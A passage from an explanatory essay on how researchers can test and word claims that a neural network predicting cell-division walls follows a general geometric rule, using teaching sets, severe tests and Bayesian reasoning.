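A few tests can also show whether the learned rule is universal if the researcher knows that the network follows one of a limited set of rules. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs to single out one rule from a known set. They call a group of examples that does this a teaching set. The teaching dimension of the set of rules is the number of examples needed for its hardest rule.

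Suppose cuboids come in 20 elongations, from 1.1 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. Each possible rule divides cuboids across the longest axis if their elongation is at or above a certain threshold, and lengthwise if it is below. If a network divides the 1.6 cuboid lengthwise and the 1.7 cuboid across, its threshold must be 1.7, and the researcher knows its answers for all 20. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) gives the same kind of example with points on a line, where the teaching dimension is 2.

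A slightly different set of possible rules requires many more tests. Suppose the network either divides every cuboid across the longest axis or does so at every elongation but one, which could be any of the 20. To show that there is no exception, the researcher has to test all 20. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes this case in general terms and adds that some infinite sets of rules have no finite teaching sets.

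A claim that a network follows a rule "for every shape" is usually in this second position, because a flexible network could break the rule on almost any shape. Teaching sets are more useful for questions about the cells themselves. If biologists were confident that an embryo cell follows one of three known rules, a single well-chosen shape could show which one. They would need other evidence that the list was complete.

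### How to word a claim of generality

Durrmeyer and colleagues conclude from their experiment with a mixture of cuboids and ellipsoids that "a single model could capture a common geometrical rule". "Could" is justified, because one success shows that something is possible. But "capture" may refer to either the network's behaviour or its mechanism, and "common" suggests a single method for both families, which the experiment didn't establish.

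The evidence supports a more modest wording: "For each rule, one network trained on cuboids and ellipsoids predicted the walls of new shapes generated in the same two ways, about as accurately as networks trained on one shape family." For Errera's rule, it would be worth adding that a cut across the longest axis gives the same walls on these shapes. A similar sentence about the embryo should include the fact that a network trained without 16BI cells failed to predict their walls.

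Stronger evidence would allow stronger wording, as in these examples.

| Evidence | What a researcher could write |
|---|---|
| No failures on 299 random cuboids | "The network fails on less than 1% of cuboids from this recipe, with 95% confidence." |
| A worst-case search without a failure | "A search of 100,000 cuboids from this recipe found no failure." |
| A built-in symmetry | "Turning the cell by 90° turns the predicted wall by 90°, whether or not the wall is right." |
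| A formal proof for a range | "The predicted wall is within this tolerance for every cuboid in this range." |
| A check of all 64 colouring cases, with rounding | "The network is right for every curve, if it runs for long enough." |

Scientists accept general laws without testing every case. They accepted Newton's law without measuring the gravity of every planet, so it is too strict to demand certainty. But they don't accept a law just because it has many successes. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose rejection of induction is covered in *The Problem of Induction* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a theory earns its standing by surviving severe tests, which are serious attempts to refute it that it would probably fail if it were false.

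Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to follow Errera's rule or to cut across the longest axis. Correct answers on ten thousand cuboids do not change those odds, because both rules predict the same walls. The researcher then tests one triangular prism on which the rules disagree. Suppose a network that follows Errera's rule has a 90% chance of drawing the wall that Errera's rule predicts, and a network that follows the other rule has a 5% chance of drawing it. If the network draws that wall, the probability that it follows Errera's rule rises from 50% to about 95%.

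Perin and Deny's test on the missing pose was severe in this sense, because a network that hadn't learned the symmetry was likely to fail it. The networks passed the ordinary test without having learned the symmetry, so that test wasn't severe. Severe tests can rule out the rival rules that someone has a reason to take seriously, though not every grue-like rule.

A law that has passed severe tests may still have limits. Astronomers used Newton's law to find Neptune in 1846, but it could not fully account for the orbit of Mercury. Physicists still use the law where gravity is weak and speeds are low. A claim about a network is also more likely to last if it states its range. If a network trained on cuboids and ellipsoids failed on a dumbbell, that would refute the claim that it follows Errera's rule for every shape, but not a claim limited to cuboids and ellipsoids.
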